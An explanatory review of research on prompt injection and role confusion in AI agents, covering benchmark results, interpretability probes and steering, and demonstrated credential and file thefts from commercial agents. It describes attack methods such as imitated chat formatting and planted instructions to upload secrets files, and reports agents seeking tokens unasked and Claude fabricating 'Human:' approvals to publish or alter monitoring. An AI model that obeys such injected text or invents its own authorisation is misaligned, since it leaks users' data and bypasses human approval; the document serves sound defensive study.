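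Edelman and colleagues therefore added a control. For each model, they drew more than 100 random pairs of tasks from AgentDojo's workspace family, one for the user and one for the attacker. In the control, the user asked for the first task and then, once the agent had finished it, for the attacker's task. In the injection test, the user asked only for the first task, and the attacker's request appeared inside a tool result, with formatting and wording that imitated a user's message.

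| Model | Ratio | Carried out when injected | Carried out when the user asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

The ratio is the injection rate divided by the control rate. At 100%, the agent does what the attacker asks as often as it would for the user, and at 0% it never obeys the injection. GPT-5.4's ratio of 96% means that it obeyed requests almost as often when they came through a tool as when they came from the user, although fewer than half of the attacks succeeded. The ratio is a better guide than the injection rate to whether a model keeps track of roles, but the injection rate better measures how often these particular attacks do harm.

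Claude Opus 5 has a ratio above 100%, meaning it carried out injected requests more often than genuine ones. Edelman and colleagues attribute this to chance, because 100% is within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 did noticeably better than the rest, but they still carried out injected requests about two-thirds as often as genuine ones.

Edelman and colleagues made the test easier for the attacker by inserting the attacker's text unescaped, because they wanted to test the models and not the data formats. Escaping rewrites characters such as quotation marks and line breaks as codes, which makes imitation formatting look less like the real thing. Tool software often escapes results when it returns them in a data format such as JSON or YAML, and AgentDojo does so by default. The attacker still could not create genuine special tokens, so a model that followed the correct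 rule would have resisted every attack. The figures are not comparable with other published AgentDojo results.

They also ran stricter tests on two of the models. GPT-5.4's ratio was 86.6% with AgentDojo's usual YAML output and 82.6% with escaped JSON. The attack did not work on Claude Opus 5 with YAML, but the ratio was 83.6% with escaped JSON. The 95% confidence intervals for these three ratios extend about 8 to 10 points either way. Escaping seems to help somewhat, and in one case a great deal, but it is not dependable protection. A tool that passes on a web page as plain text would be closer to the permissive test.

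Edelman and colleagues also built a simpler set of tasks, in which the agent reads something with one tool and then takes one action with another, such as adding a meeting from an email to the calendar. The user's task and the attacker's task come from the same pool of 24, which covers bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and climate control. Any request that is an attack in one episode is a legitimate instruction in another, so a model can't do well by learning which requests look malicious.

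Without an attack, every model made the right tool call more than 95% of the time. Under attack, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 carried out the attacker's task in 100% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 98.8% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 98.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 72.5%, but its 96% ratio on AgentDojo suggests that this resistance is not general. The tasks are short, and some would be harmless even if an attacker requested them, though about a third of the attack cases involved something sensitive, such as wiring money or forwarding a document. In this setting, most of the models had almost no defence when the content of a request didn't reveal that it was an attack.

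### Imitated formatting and genuine special tokens

Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) had found a strong effect of imitated formatting a year earlier. In *ChatInject*, they took malicious instructions that usually failed as plain text and put them in an imitation of the target model's own chat format. Across six open models, the average attack success rate on AgentDojo was 5.18% with plain text and 32.05% with the imitated format. On InjecAgent, a benchmark that checks whether an agent calls the attacker's tool after reading a poisoned tool result, the imitation raised the average from 15.13% to 45.90%.

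The averages combine very different results. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 51.4% on gpt-oss-120b, and from 6.1% to 19.3% on xAI's Grok-2. On InjecAgent, Grok-2's rate barely changed, from 16.5% to 17.7%. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because Grok-2's format separates roles only lightly, so the model gives little weight to an imitation of it. If so, clear role markers have a drawback, because a model that learns to trust them may also trust copies.

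These results don't show why the attack worked. It might have worked because the text looked like a chat format, or because some software converts typed special tokens into real ones.

In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations by sending models identical characters in two encodings, one in which the forged markers reached the model as special tokens and one in which they arrived as ordinary text. Because the ordinary encoding uses more tokens, they added the same number of extra tokens elsewhere in the comparison text. On Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B, ordinary encoding lowered attack success on InjecAgent by 39 to 66 percentage points. These models therefore distinguish, to a large extent, genuine special tokens from copies.

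On Qwen3-8B the difference was only 8 points. While reasoning, that model recognised the forged message from its text, which helped it accept the forgery. When Zhan and colleagues suppressed the reasoning, the difference grew to 50 points. They also compared models before and after instruction tuning, and in every pair the tuned model had the stronger preference for genuine special tokens. Instruction tuning therefore moves models towards the correct rule, but not all the way.

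This makes the findings of Edelman and colleagues more striking, since their attacks never contained a genuine special token. They acknowledge that Zhan and colleagues found such attacks weaker, but report that a well-made imitation still works on recent models, including closed ones. A preference for the genuine token is of limited use if a model also accepts a good copy when no genuine token nearby contradicts it.

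### Position as a further cue

Models can also use a text's position as a clue to its role. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, discovered this while trying to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to treat system text as instructions and user text as data. They fine-tuned it on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text could be read as either an instruction or data. For instance, if the system message asked the model to sort questions into types, it had to classify the user's question instead of answering it.

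The fine-tuned model resisted attacks that were not in its training data. Its resistance rate rose from 4% to 33% on one set of attempts to extract the system message, and reached about 90% on other sets. But when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's output hardly changed, because it had learned to follow certain types of task regardless of which message they were in.

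Wang and colleagues added swapped examples to the training data, and resistance to the extraction attacks rose to 96%. The improvement largely disappeared when they put a few harmless general sentences ahead of the main instruction in the system message. In a simple password check, accuracy fell from 100% to below 50%. Blank filler had a similar effect, as did changing only the position numbers the model receives with each token. Distance from the start of the input was therefore enough to cause the failure. The model treated the first text as the system's and everything after it as having roughly equal authority.

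The researchers suspect that pretraining makes models very good at recognizing the first tokens of an input, while special tokens are rare in pretraining data and give a weaker signal. Extra training on the tokens that delimit roles raised resistance to extraction attacks only from 33% to 35%. The researchers could have covered the new weakness with more examples, but they expected further shortcuts to appear, much as one faulty rule replaced another in the toy network of Edelman and colleagues. They tested only system and user messages, on two fairly small models. Their result fits the finding of Ye and colleagues that position outweighed the system tag inside gpt-oss-20b.

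An attacker can't move a web page to the start of the input, but a late position can also be an advantage. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models harmless but contradictory instructions, such as different ways to capitalise the names in a data file. They kept the wording fixed and varied the order of the instructions, the role they appeared under and the text label naming their source. They ran most models both with and without reasoning, for a total of 26 configurations, and scored almost 1.9 million replies.

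When two contradictory lines were in the same message, models followed the first one 72% to 95% of the time in every configuration. When the lines were in separate messages, the result depended on the model family. The table shows how often models followed the later of two messages, for pairs drawn from the user, a tool and a saved note, tested in both orders. It also shows how often they followed the operator's policy, placed first in the system or developer message, over a later line.

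| Model family | Later message wins | Operator's policy wins when placed first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 69–89% | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60–81% | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss | 51–58% | 63–76% |

The Qwen 3 models mostly followed whichever message came last, while the gpt-oss models mostly followed the developer. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank messages by role, which may explain the difference, but the families also differ in chat format, and the gpt-oss family has only two members. Laddha and colleagues point out that a preference for later text also favours injected lines. In the programmer's case, the web page arrives after the request for a summary, so on a Qwen model the attacker's line would have this advantage even if it didn't pose as the user.

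Models also sometimes followed a tool result over the user even when it was correctly labeled. When the two conflicted, gpt-oss-20b sided with the user 77% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 69%, and Qwen3-14B without reasoning 53%. Following the tool was not necessarily a mistake, because the tool in these tests read a configuration file, which is a more reasonable source of instructions than a stranger's web page. The tests also don't show which role a model assigned to each line. A model may recognize that a line came from a tool and still follow it because it is the most recent.

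Balp-Straffon and colleagues found similar variety in how models handle conflicts between system and user messages. Of their eight models, some gave an instruction more weight when it came through the system message, some gave it less, and for some it made little difference. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts. Much of the evidence on role confusion comes from the gpt-oss models, so it may not apply well to other model families.

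### Does style dominate?

Edelman and colleagues describe Ye and colleagues as proposing that models determine roles from style alone. Ye and colleagues' slogans suggest this, but their claim is somewhat broader. In a footnote, they extend their point about style to other cues that an attacker controls, including position and plain statements of who is speaking. They also placed the same command in many frames, some of which imitated the chat formats of other models, and found that the command's Userness changed with the frame. Because the command's wording stayed the same, this is an effect of structure in Edelman and colleagues' sense.

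The two groups agree that cues an attacker controls can override a correct tag. But later evidence counts against the idea that style is always the strongest cue. Gemini 3.6 Flash is the clearest counterexample, because imitation structure misled it even around random text, while misleading wording hardly ever did. Ye and colleagues measured style against genuine tags in four open models, and their result may not hold for a model later trained to resist misleading wording.

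Their statement that "the boundary does not exist in latent space" (the model's internal activations) is harder to reconcile with the 39 to 66 points that genuine special tokens added in Zhan and colleagues' tests. One possible explanation is that the two groups used different kinds of text. Ordinary chat messages sound so much like a user that a tool tag can do little to change how the model represents them. Attackers' commands sound less like a user, and those that Ye and colleagues probed averaged only 51% Userness. Such a command would have a content score close to zero in Edelman and colleagues' weighted sum of content and tag, so even a modest weight on the tag could decide the outcome. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it would explain why style can dominate in a conversation about gardening while formatting makes most of the difference in an attack.

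## Does the mistaken role cause the obedience?

An agent that uploads the secrets file may have mistaken the attacker's line for the programmer's, which is a failure of perception, or it may have identified the source correctly and obeyed anyway, which is a failure of obedience. These failures need different fixes. Training a model to rank pages below users won't help if it mistakes the page for the user, and clearer role tags won't help if it already identifies the source correctly.

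In the tests by Edelman and colleagues, misreading a planted request was correlated with acting on it, but the two could be separate effects of the same text.

### Why watching the reply isn't enough

Researchers usually test the instruction hierarchy by giving a model contradictory instructions and seeing which one it follows. IHEval, a 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, did this on 13 models, with instructions from the system message, the user, earlier conversation and tools. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) set system messages against user messages and found that six models did not rank the two consistently, even when the conflict was only about simple formatting.

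When a model follows the user, its reply doesn't show whether it misread the system message or read it correctly and favored the user. Models also rarely mention the conflict. In the tests by Laddha and colleagues, a keyword search found that at most 3% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned the disagreement or hedged.

Laddha and colleagues identify another problem with these benchmarks, which is that changing a text's source usually also changes its position, its role and the label that names it. They tested the three separately. Surprisingly, in tasks about which tool to call or which file to write, all 26 configurations followed an operator's policy less often when it came first in the real system or developer message than when the same text came first in a user message under a typed label, by 6 to 49 percentage points. A benchmark that changed all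 three together would have recorded only that the model didn't follow the operator's policy.

### Looking inside before the model answers

Ye and colleagues used their role probes to look for misperception in conflicts of this kind. They took 160 prompts from *Control Illusion*, each with one instruction in the system message and a conflicting one in the user message. Before gpt-oss-20b wrote anything, they measured how strongly it represented the text as system text and as user text. They then tried to use the ratio of the two scores to predict whether the model would follow the user's instruction.

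AUC (area under the curve) measures how good the predictions are. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ratio of role scores reached 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens, 0.60 for the average size of the activations and 0.52 for shuffled labels. The model's perception of roles therefore seems related to the failures that behavioural studies recorded. But the ratio would still rank a success as riskier than a failure in about a quarter of pairs, so other causes could also matter a good deal.

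*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) points more toward a failure of obedience than a mistaken role. Probes showed that a model represented conflicts between system and user instructions but didn't consistently prefer the system's. When social cues such as authority marked one side as dominant, the model represented the conflict less clearly but consistently followed the dominant side. This doesn't rule out misperception, because a model can represent that two instructions disagree without representing which one came from the developer.

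### One command in many frames

For web pages, Ye and colleagues base their causal argument on an experiment that put the same command, to send out a secrets file, in 212 different frames. A frame is the text immediately around the command. Some frames named a user, an assistant or a tool as the source, and others gave no role. The researchers put the framed command in Wikipedia articles and asked gpt-oss-20b to summarise them. In 1,000 attempts with randomly drawn frames and articles, the agent sent the file 2% of the time when the command's Userness was in the lowest group and 70% of the time when it was in the highest.

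The Userness score covered only the command's tokens, which were the same in every attempt, so differences in wording can't explain the result. The researchers also measured the score before the agent produced any output, so the decision to obey can't have raised it.

Ye and colleagues make a similar argument about forged reasoning, in which the attacker imitates the model's private reasoning instead of a user. They compared forgeries written in the model's own reasoning style with versions that another model had reworded into ordinary prose while keeping the argument. Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the group that the probe rated least like reasoning to 90% in the group it rated most like reasoning. In the April 2026 version of their paper, they wrote that this "confirms the causal pathway" from style through role confusion to failure, but in the later version they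 write that it "supports the pathway". The weaker wording is more accurate because rewording a passage changes many things besides its apparent role, and any of them might affect whether the model complies.

### An attempt to move the cause directly

In 2026, Owain Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses), repeated the work on forged reasoning with gpt-oss-20b and a single consumer graphics card. Mogford found the same main effects, though not at exactly the same sizes, and doubted only the explanation. Mogford compared the probe to a thermometer, which can be used to detect illness, though cooling it doesn't cure the patient. Likewise, the probe's score for reasoning might correlate with whatever makes the model comply without being part of the cause.

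To test this, Mogford left the text alone and changed the model's hidden states. One way to do so is steering, which adds a fixed vector v to the hidden state h while the model reads:

h′ = h + α · v

The number α sets the strength and direction of the push. If the model acts on the feature that the probe measures, pushing a reworded forgery towards "reasoning" should make it succeed more often. Mogford tried this on 16 harmful questions, and it changed the probe's score but not the model's behaviour. Even when steering had brought both kinds of forgery to a reasoning score of about 93%, the reworded ones succeeded 25% of the time and the styled ones 75%.

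This result seemed to show clearly that the mistaken role accompanies the obedience without causing it. Mogford then ran a positive control to check that steering could change the model's decision at all, using the difference between the model's states in successful and refused attempts as the steering direction. Pushing reworded forgeries towards compliance should have raised their success rate, but it fell from 25% to 19%, a difference of one question out of 16. Pushing styled forgeries towards refusal lowered theirs only from 75% to 62%. Since the control had not shown that steering could change the decision, its failure with the reasoning direction was uninformative, and Mogford withdrew the claim.

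Mogford then tried patching, which replaces hidden states from one run of a model with those from another. For each question, Mogford copied the states of the reworded forgery over those of the styled one. Success fell from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size reduced it just as much. Mogford also swapped only the part of the state that the role probes measure, amplifying it until it was large enough to matter. The effect was statistically indistinguishable from that of swapping an equally amplified random part.

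An attack that depends on a delicate internal state is presumably easy to break, so a drop in success is weak evidence about which part of the state mattered. With 16 questions, the test could have detected only a very large difference between the role part and the random part.

Mogford still leans towards the view that the probe's score is a sign of obedience rather than a measure of its cause, partly because about 95% of the difference between the hidden states of styled and reworded forgeries lies outside the directions the probe measures. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since rewording a paragraph must change a great deal that has no bearing on compliance. Mogford's better reason is that, among forgeries of the same style, the score no longer predicted which would succeed, as it should if it tracked the cause closely.

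All of these experiments concern forged reasoning. Mogford did not test commands labelled as a user's, so these results do not change the findings of the experiment with 212 frames.

### Does a label work only through the perceived role?

Charles Ye, the original paper's first author, replied in the comments as charlescye. Ye agreed that the probes recover "downstream measurements of the internal role feature" and not the vector that drives behaviour. Ye added that the team's own steering experiments had looked good at first but were not robust. In Ye's view, this doesn't affect the paper's claim that role confusion causes obedience, whichever direction in the activations carries it.

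Ye's defence borrows a method from economics called instrumental variables. Researchers who want to know whether a training course raises wages can't usually force people to attend, but they can send invitations at random. If the invited group earns more, and an invitation can only affect wages by getting people to attend, the course must be responsible. In Ye's version, the frame around the command is the invitation:

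frame → perceived role → obedience

The researchers drew the frames at random, and the frames clearly changed Userness, so the experiment meets two of the method's requirements. The method also requires that a frame affect obedience only through the perceived role, which random assignment can't guarantee.

Ye argues for this last requirement by elimination. If Userness and success rise together, then role confusion causes success, success causes role confusion, or something else causes both. Success can't cause the confusion because it comes afterward. A hidden common cause would have to vary with genuine role tags when the content stays the same, respond to fake declarations of a role, and influence compliance. Ye concludes that any realistic cause that meets these conditions is either the role itself or part of it.

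But a frame could raise Userness and, by a separate route, make the agent more willing to act. The frame itself would then be the common cause, and no single hidden factor would have to meet all of Ye's conditions. There is also a plausible factor that does meet them. A model might represent whether a passage is something to carry out or something to read, without representing who wrote it. Genuine user tags usually go with text to carry out and tool tags with text to read, so a fake label could shift this judgement too. Ye could fairly call it a component of role, but an agent can treat a line as an order without thinking the programmer wrote it.

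The paper's data leave this open. In a regression, the role that a frame declared still helped to predict success after the researchers controlled for Userness. A second route would produce this result, but so would an imperfect measure. Userness is an average over tokens from one layer, and it probably misses part of how the model represents the role. More attempts of the same kind would not show which explanation is right.

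### Pushing a command from "tool" to "user"

*steering role confusion* (2026), a post from the July 2026 cohort of a programme hosted by the Cambridge-Boston Alignment Initiative, reports a more direct test, this time with user labels. Its authors took a Wikipedia article and added a command to send out a secrets file. A typed label above the command named either a user or a tool. They recorded gpt-oss-20b's hidden states for the command's tokens in both versions, then subtracted the average state under the tool label from the average under the user label to get a vector for steering from "tool" to "user".

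Adding the vector to the model's states for commands under a tool label raised the attack success rate from almost zero to nearly 80% as the strength increased. Subtracting it for commands under a user label reduced success to almost zero. The researchers made 50 attempts at each strength, with 20 for a random vector as a control, and report that success was higher with the push towards "user" than with the random vector.

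The rise is better evidence than the fall. Mogford's random changes showed that an attack can fail for almost any reason, but random damage is unlikely to make an agent find a file and send it to a remote server. The typed label still named a tool in these attempts, so the change in the model's internal state was enough to override it. However, the vector contains everything that differs between the effects of the two labels. If a user label also makes a command look like something to carry out, the vector includes that effect as well as any change in the perceived author. The experiment strongly suggests that the internal changes a user label produces help cause the obedience, but it can't show that the change in perceived author is responsible. It also covers only one model.

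### Directions that predict and directions that control

According to the post, Mogford's steering may have failed partly because a probe's direction is fitted to predict roles, not to change behaviour. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found a similar mismatch in Llama-3.1-8B, which nearly always follows the user over the system message. They tested steering on four kinds of conflict between the two. Before steering, the model followed the system message 13% of the time, excluding broken or repetitive replies. Steering with the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised this to only 16%. Steering with the average of four directions, each fitted to one kind of conflict, raised it to 53%, although the rate hardly changed in two of the eight combinations they tested.

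The best probe for predicting which side would win also beat, by 17 percentage points, a classifier given only the type of conflict, its direction and the phrasing styles. This shows that Llama forms some internal signal of the outcome even though it usually disregards the system message. Because the probes predict which side wins rather than who wrote each piece of text, they can't show whether Llama misread the system message.

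A behavioural comparison from the same study seems more promising. Llama followed an instruction 29 percentage points less often when it was in the system message than when it came first in a user message that also contained the opposing instruction. A model that didn't detect the system role would presumably show no such gap. But Laddha and colleagues found that other models followed the first of two conflicting lines much more often when both were in the same message, so separating the instructions might explain the gap even if the role had no effect.

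Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, provide a real example of Mogford's thermometer. Working mainly with Qwen-2.5-7B, they looked for how the model distinguishes text to carry out from text to read. In some prompts the user asked the model to execute a command, and in others to summarise a note containing the same command. They took the difference between the average hidden states for the two kinds of prompt as a direction from data to instruction. A probe could still tell the two uses apart, with an AUC of 0.92, when the researchers reversed which use went with quotation marks.

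They then applied the direction to 192 AgentDojo runs, half of them successful attacks. At the best layer, it separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.84. But when they edited the model's states along this direction in a separate set of attacks, the success rate stayed close to its original 34.6%. Editing along a direction fitted to successful and failed attacks in the same group of tasks lowered it to 21.2%. So the first direction predicted obedience well but had almost no effect on it. Yu and colleagues found the same contrast on Llama-3.1-8B.

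The direction did affect the model's choice in a simpler test. The model had to choose between a weather tool and a calculator, and the researchers patched in states from a request for the other tool. In layers 18 to 22, replacing only the component along the instruction direction changed the choice in 82% to 98% of cases, while replacing everything else changed it in 4% to 7%. In layers 8 to 16, replacing that component never changed the choice, although the distinction was already readable there.

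This result is a little strange as evidence about roles, because both requests were genuine instructions. A direction that measured only "instruction or data" should have had about the same value for both, so swapping it should have done little. The direction evidently also carried information about the choice of tool. The test still weakens Mogford's argument from the 95%, because swapping a single direction out of thousands changed nearly every decision.

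## What can an attacker get from an agent that can read files?

The harm from an agent obeying a line on a web page depends on what the agent can do next, regardless of why it obeyed. If it can open files and run shell commands, one misread sentence can lead it to read a file and then make a network request.

### Acting with the user's permissions

A coding agent normally runs under the programmer's account, so the operating system lets it open any file the programmer can open. Its requests to outside servers look like any other traffic from the programmer's machine. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything to reach the secrets file, because the agent already has access.

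Office agents have similar access to company accounts. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork can read and act on the data its user's Microsoft permissions cover. In *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026), the security firm PromptArmor showed that planted text could make the agent leak financial and personal information through emails and Teams messages that it sent without asking the user for approval.

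An attacker who passes for the user can only get the agent to do what it would do for the user. Edelman and colleagues point out that this is still enough to steal information, impersonate the user and gain access to the user's systems. An attacker might get further by adding a jailbreak, a technique for making a model do things it would normally refuse to do for anyone. But an attacker targeting a programmer's agent may not need a jailbreak, because programmers do ask agents to read configuration files and copy them to servers. A request to upload such a file is not obviously malicious if it seems to come from the programmer.

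### What a secrets file opens

Programmers keep passwords in a separate secrets file so that they don't publish them along with the code. This also puts the credentials for several systems in one file with a predictable name.

A key to a cloud account may let an attacker read stored files or rent computers at the owner's expense. A database password may open customer records, and a token for a code repository may give access to private code. If the token also permits changes, the attacker could add code that other people later run. How useful a credential is to an attacker depends on the limits its owner has set, and can range from very little for a key that only reads one folder of test data to access to a whole company for an administrator's key.

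Agents sometimes search for credentials even when nobody has attacked them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's own use of its coding agent, Claude Code. One agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Another got a login error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other tokens it could use. Anthropic attributes such incidents to an overeager model taking more initiative than its user intended. An attacker who injects a request to gather credentials is therefore asking for something that agents occasionally do on their own.

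Closing the agent stops it from sending anything more, but the attacker can still use a stolen key from another computer until the owner notices the theft and revokes the key. If the key allows it, the attacker can also create new accounts or keys, which may keep working after the owner revokes the original. Nobody can take back data that the attacker has already copied.

An agent can also give an attacker lasting access without reading a secrets file. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested agents that operate a web browser where the user is already logged in. A short note on a page, written as a workflow instruction, led them to approve an outside service's request for access to the user's account, or to register an attacker's chosen address for automatic notifications. The user had asked for neither. This happened in all 73 attack runs without a defence, across two models. The runs took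 place in a purpose-built test environment, so they are weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed in commercial browsers. Access of this kind is meant to persist, and it would presumably last until the user found and withdrew it.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Untrusted content is any text or image an attacker could control.

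The programmer's agent can read a private secrets file, it reads a web page written by a stranger, and its shell can contact outside servers. Removing any one of these would prevent this theft. If the agent couldn't reach the secrets file, it would have no passwords to send. If it read only the programmer's own documents, it would never read the attacker's line. If it couldn't contact outside servers, it might still print the passwords in its summary, but only the programmer would see them.

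A programmer can easily give an agent all three by accident, because one tool can supply more than one of them. A programmer who cuts off the shell's network access might overlook the web fetcher, which also sends something out whenever it requests a page, since the server receives the address and an address can contain data. Willison notes that information can leak in the same way when an image loads or the user clicks a link.

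A single tool can let an agent read private data, read text written by strangers, and send data out. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The connector could read the user's private code and public bug reports, which anyone can file, and it could publish proposed changes. It used the Model Context Protocol, a standard for plugging tools into agents. Willison worries that this standard encourages people to combine tools from different makers, none of whom can protect against the risks of the combination.

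The trifecta describes when data theft is possible, but other kinds of harm don't require all three of its conditions. An agent with no outside connection could still delete files or damage the code it is working on. In the browser experiment, the agent did not have to collect or send any private data, because the outside service could use its new access to fetch the data later.

The trifecta also doesn't measure how likely a theft is, because an agent with all three capabilities may still ignore the attacker. In August 2026, Willison (2026) discussed an Anthropic evaluation in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models, but he wanted more independent confirmation.

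### Thefts demonstrated on real products

The best-documented case is an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack, which the security firm Aim Labs worked out in January 2025. Copilot could read an employee's emails and every file the employee could open. An outsider only had to send the employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot could retrieve that email together with internal documents and follow the instructions in it. Confidential details then reached the attacker's server as soon as the program displayed Copilot's answer, without the employee clicking anything.

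Microsoft classified the flaw as critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, the month before Aim Labs published the attack. There was no evidence that anyone had used the attack against a real target.

The only known thefts of data through EchoLeak were researchers' own demonstrations, so Reddy and Gujral overstate the case when they call it the first known case of prompt injection "being weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a working product. It may not have been the first of its kind either. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes it as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Vendors had promptly fixed most of those earlier attacks, usually by blocking the route the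 data took out.

PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a case from November 2025 that is closer to the programmer's story. A user asks Antigravity, Google's AI code editor, to follow a guide found on the web. A passage planted in the guide tells the agent to collect code and credentials. Antigravity's default settings stop Gemini, the model inside it, from opening the .env file with its file reader, so Gemini reads the file through the terminal instead. Keys to an Amazon cloud account and pieces of private code end up in a log that the attacker can read.

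A user watching closely might have stopped this. But the recommended settings let the model decide when to request human review, and the editor is designed to run several agents in the background.

PromptArmor staged the attack and reports no victims. Google addresses the risk with a warning about data theft that users see when they first open Antigravity. PromptArmor took the warning as evidence that Google already knew of the risk, so it published without first reporting the problem privately. A second researcher also got the contents of a .env file out of Antigravity, by a different route. According to Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, Antigravity inherited this weakness, known since at least May 2025, from the earlier editor Windsurf.

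PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated a file theft two days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work, in January 2026. The user gave Cowork a folder of property appraisals and loan estimates, and uploaded a document that seemed to be a Skill, a file that tells Claude how to do a particular kind of task. Instructions hidden in the document made Claude upload a loan estimate containing partial social security numbers to the attacker's Anthropic account, without asking for approval.

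The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. PromptArmor reports that Opus 4.5, which it describes as more resistant to injections, also leaked customer records in a separate test. PromptArmor mentions no real victims here either.

Anthropic had advised users not to give Cowork access to sensitive local files, but PromptArmor objected that the company was also encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops. The underlying flaw predated Cowork, and Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates its discovery to October 2025. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported it to Anthropic, which acknowledged it but did not fix it. After the Cowork demonstration, Anthropic began updating Cowork's virtual machine to restrict file access, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes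 Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

All three products limited where data could go, but each time the data left through an address on the product's list of approved destinations, because an outsider could use or monitor a service there. The third part of the trifecta is evidently hard to remove from a product that needs the internet.

### None of these attacks needed to pose as the user

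As far as the published accounts show, none of the three injections posed as a message from the user. The EchoLeak email read like an ordinary business request to the employee who received it. The passage in the Antigravity guide described a tool that would supposedly help with the user's project. In the Cowork case, the instructions were in a document the user had told Claude to work from.

These cases therefore provide little evidence that attackers use role spoofing against real products, but they do show that an attacker may not need it. The Antigravity passage looked like what Wallace and colleagues call an aligned instruction, one that fits the user's request. Even a model that tracked roles perfectly, and so correctly labeled the guide as a stranger's text, might still use the tool it recommended, just as a person following installation instructions runs commands written by someone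 else.

Role confusion could still have contributed to these cases, because a model can mistake text for the user's even when the text isn't presented that way. No one outside Google or Anthropic can check this by applying a role probe to Gemini or Claude. But the cases can be explained without role confusion, and better role tracking alone might not have prevented them.

### Approvals that the model wrote itself

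Models can also mistake their own text for the user's, with no attacker involved. Dwyer (2026), in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, describes asking Claude to preview a draft article and list its five worst errors. Claude found five typos. It then wrote a message saying that the typos were intentional and the article should be published, and published it uncorrected. When Dwyer asked what had happened, Claude insisted that Dwyer had written the message.

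The damage was small because Claude then corrected the typos and republished the article. But Dwyer had turned off the permission checks and given Claude the ability to update live websites, so a false approval could have caused much more damage.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Young also reported seeing the same thing with a colleague while Claude Code was monitoring the training of other models. Between checks, the agent would write itself a message beginning with "Human:" and then act on it, sometimes changing how it monitored the training. The two saw this in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

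Another user in the same discussion saw Opus 4.6 offer to commit some changes (record them in the project's history). A reply then appeared that agreed and also requested a change to the project's default settings. The user had not written it and interrupted. Claude then accepted that the message wasn't the user's and said it had changed nothing.

It isn't clear whether the model or the software around it is at fault. Dwyer first suspected that the software labelled some of the model's internal messages as the user's, in which case the model would be correctly reading role tags that were wrong. Ye and colleagues treat the reports as role confusion, in which Claude writes something that sounds like a user and later takes it for a real instruction.

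Some details favour the second explanation. *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026), a follow-up from April, notes that people have reported similar problems with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website. The mistake seems to happen in very long conversations, close to the limit of what the model can take in. A bug report from May 2026, *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, describes false user messages from Opus 4.7 in Cursor, a code editor made by a different company. In the exchange about committing changes, the screen marked the false approval the same way as Claude's replies, not as typed input.

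None of this is conclusive, because two programs can have similar bugs and the screen may not match the tokens the model receives. A record of those tokens, including the role tags, would show whether the false message arrived under a user tag.

If the model is at fault, the label "Human:" may be a clue. In Anthropic's 2021 prompt, the model wrote this label to signal the end of its own turn. A language model can continue either side of a dialogue, and normally stops before writing the user's part. The reports are consistent with a model that occasionally fails to stop, writes the user's part, and then treats that text as a genuine message from the user. This would be a more basic mistake than confusing a web page with the user, because the model would be attributing text it had just written to someone else.

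A participant in the LessWrong discussion worried that a model under pressure to pass a test might invent a user who allows it to skip the test, and would then have no conflict between obeying its instructions and cheating. This is speculation, and the reported cases look more like accidents, but an invented permission has the same effect on the model's next action either way.

### Where the user's word authorises an action

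Coding agents usually request the user's approval before doing something risky, so Ye and colleagues describe the user role as the "authorization channel" for consequential actions. If a model mistakes a web page's text, or its own, for the user's reply, it can treat an action as approved when nobody has approved it.

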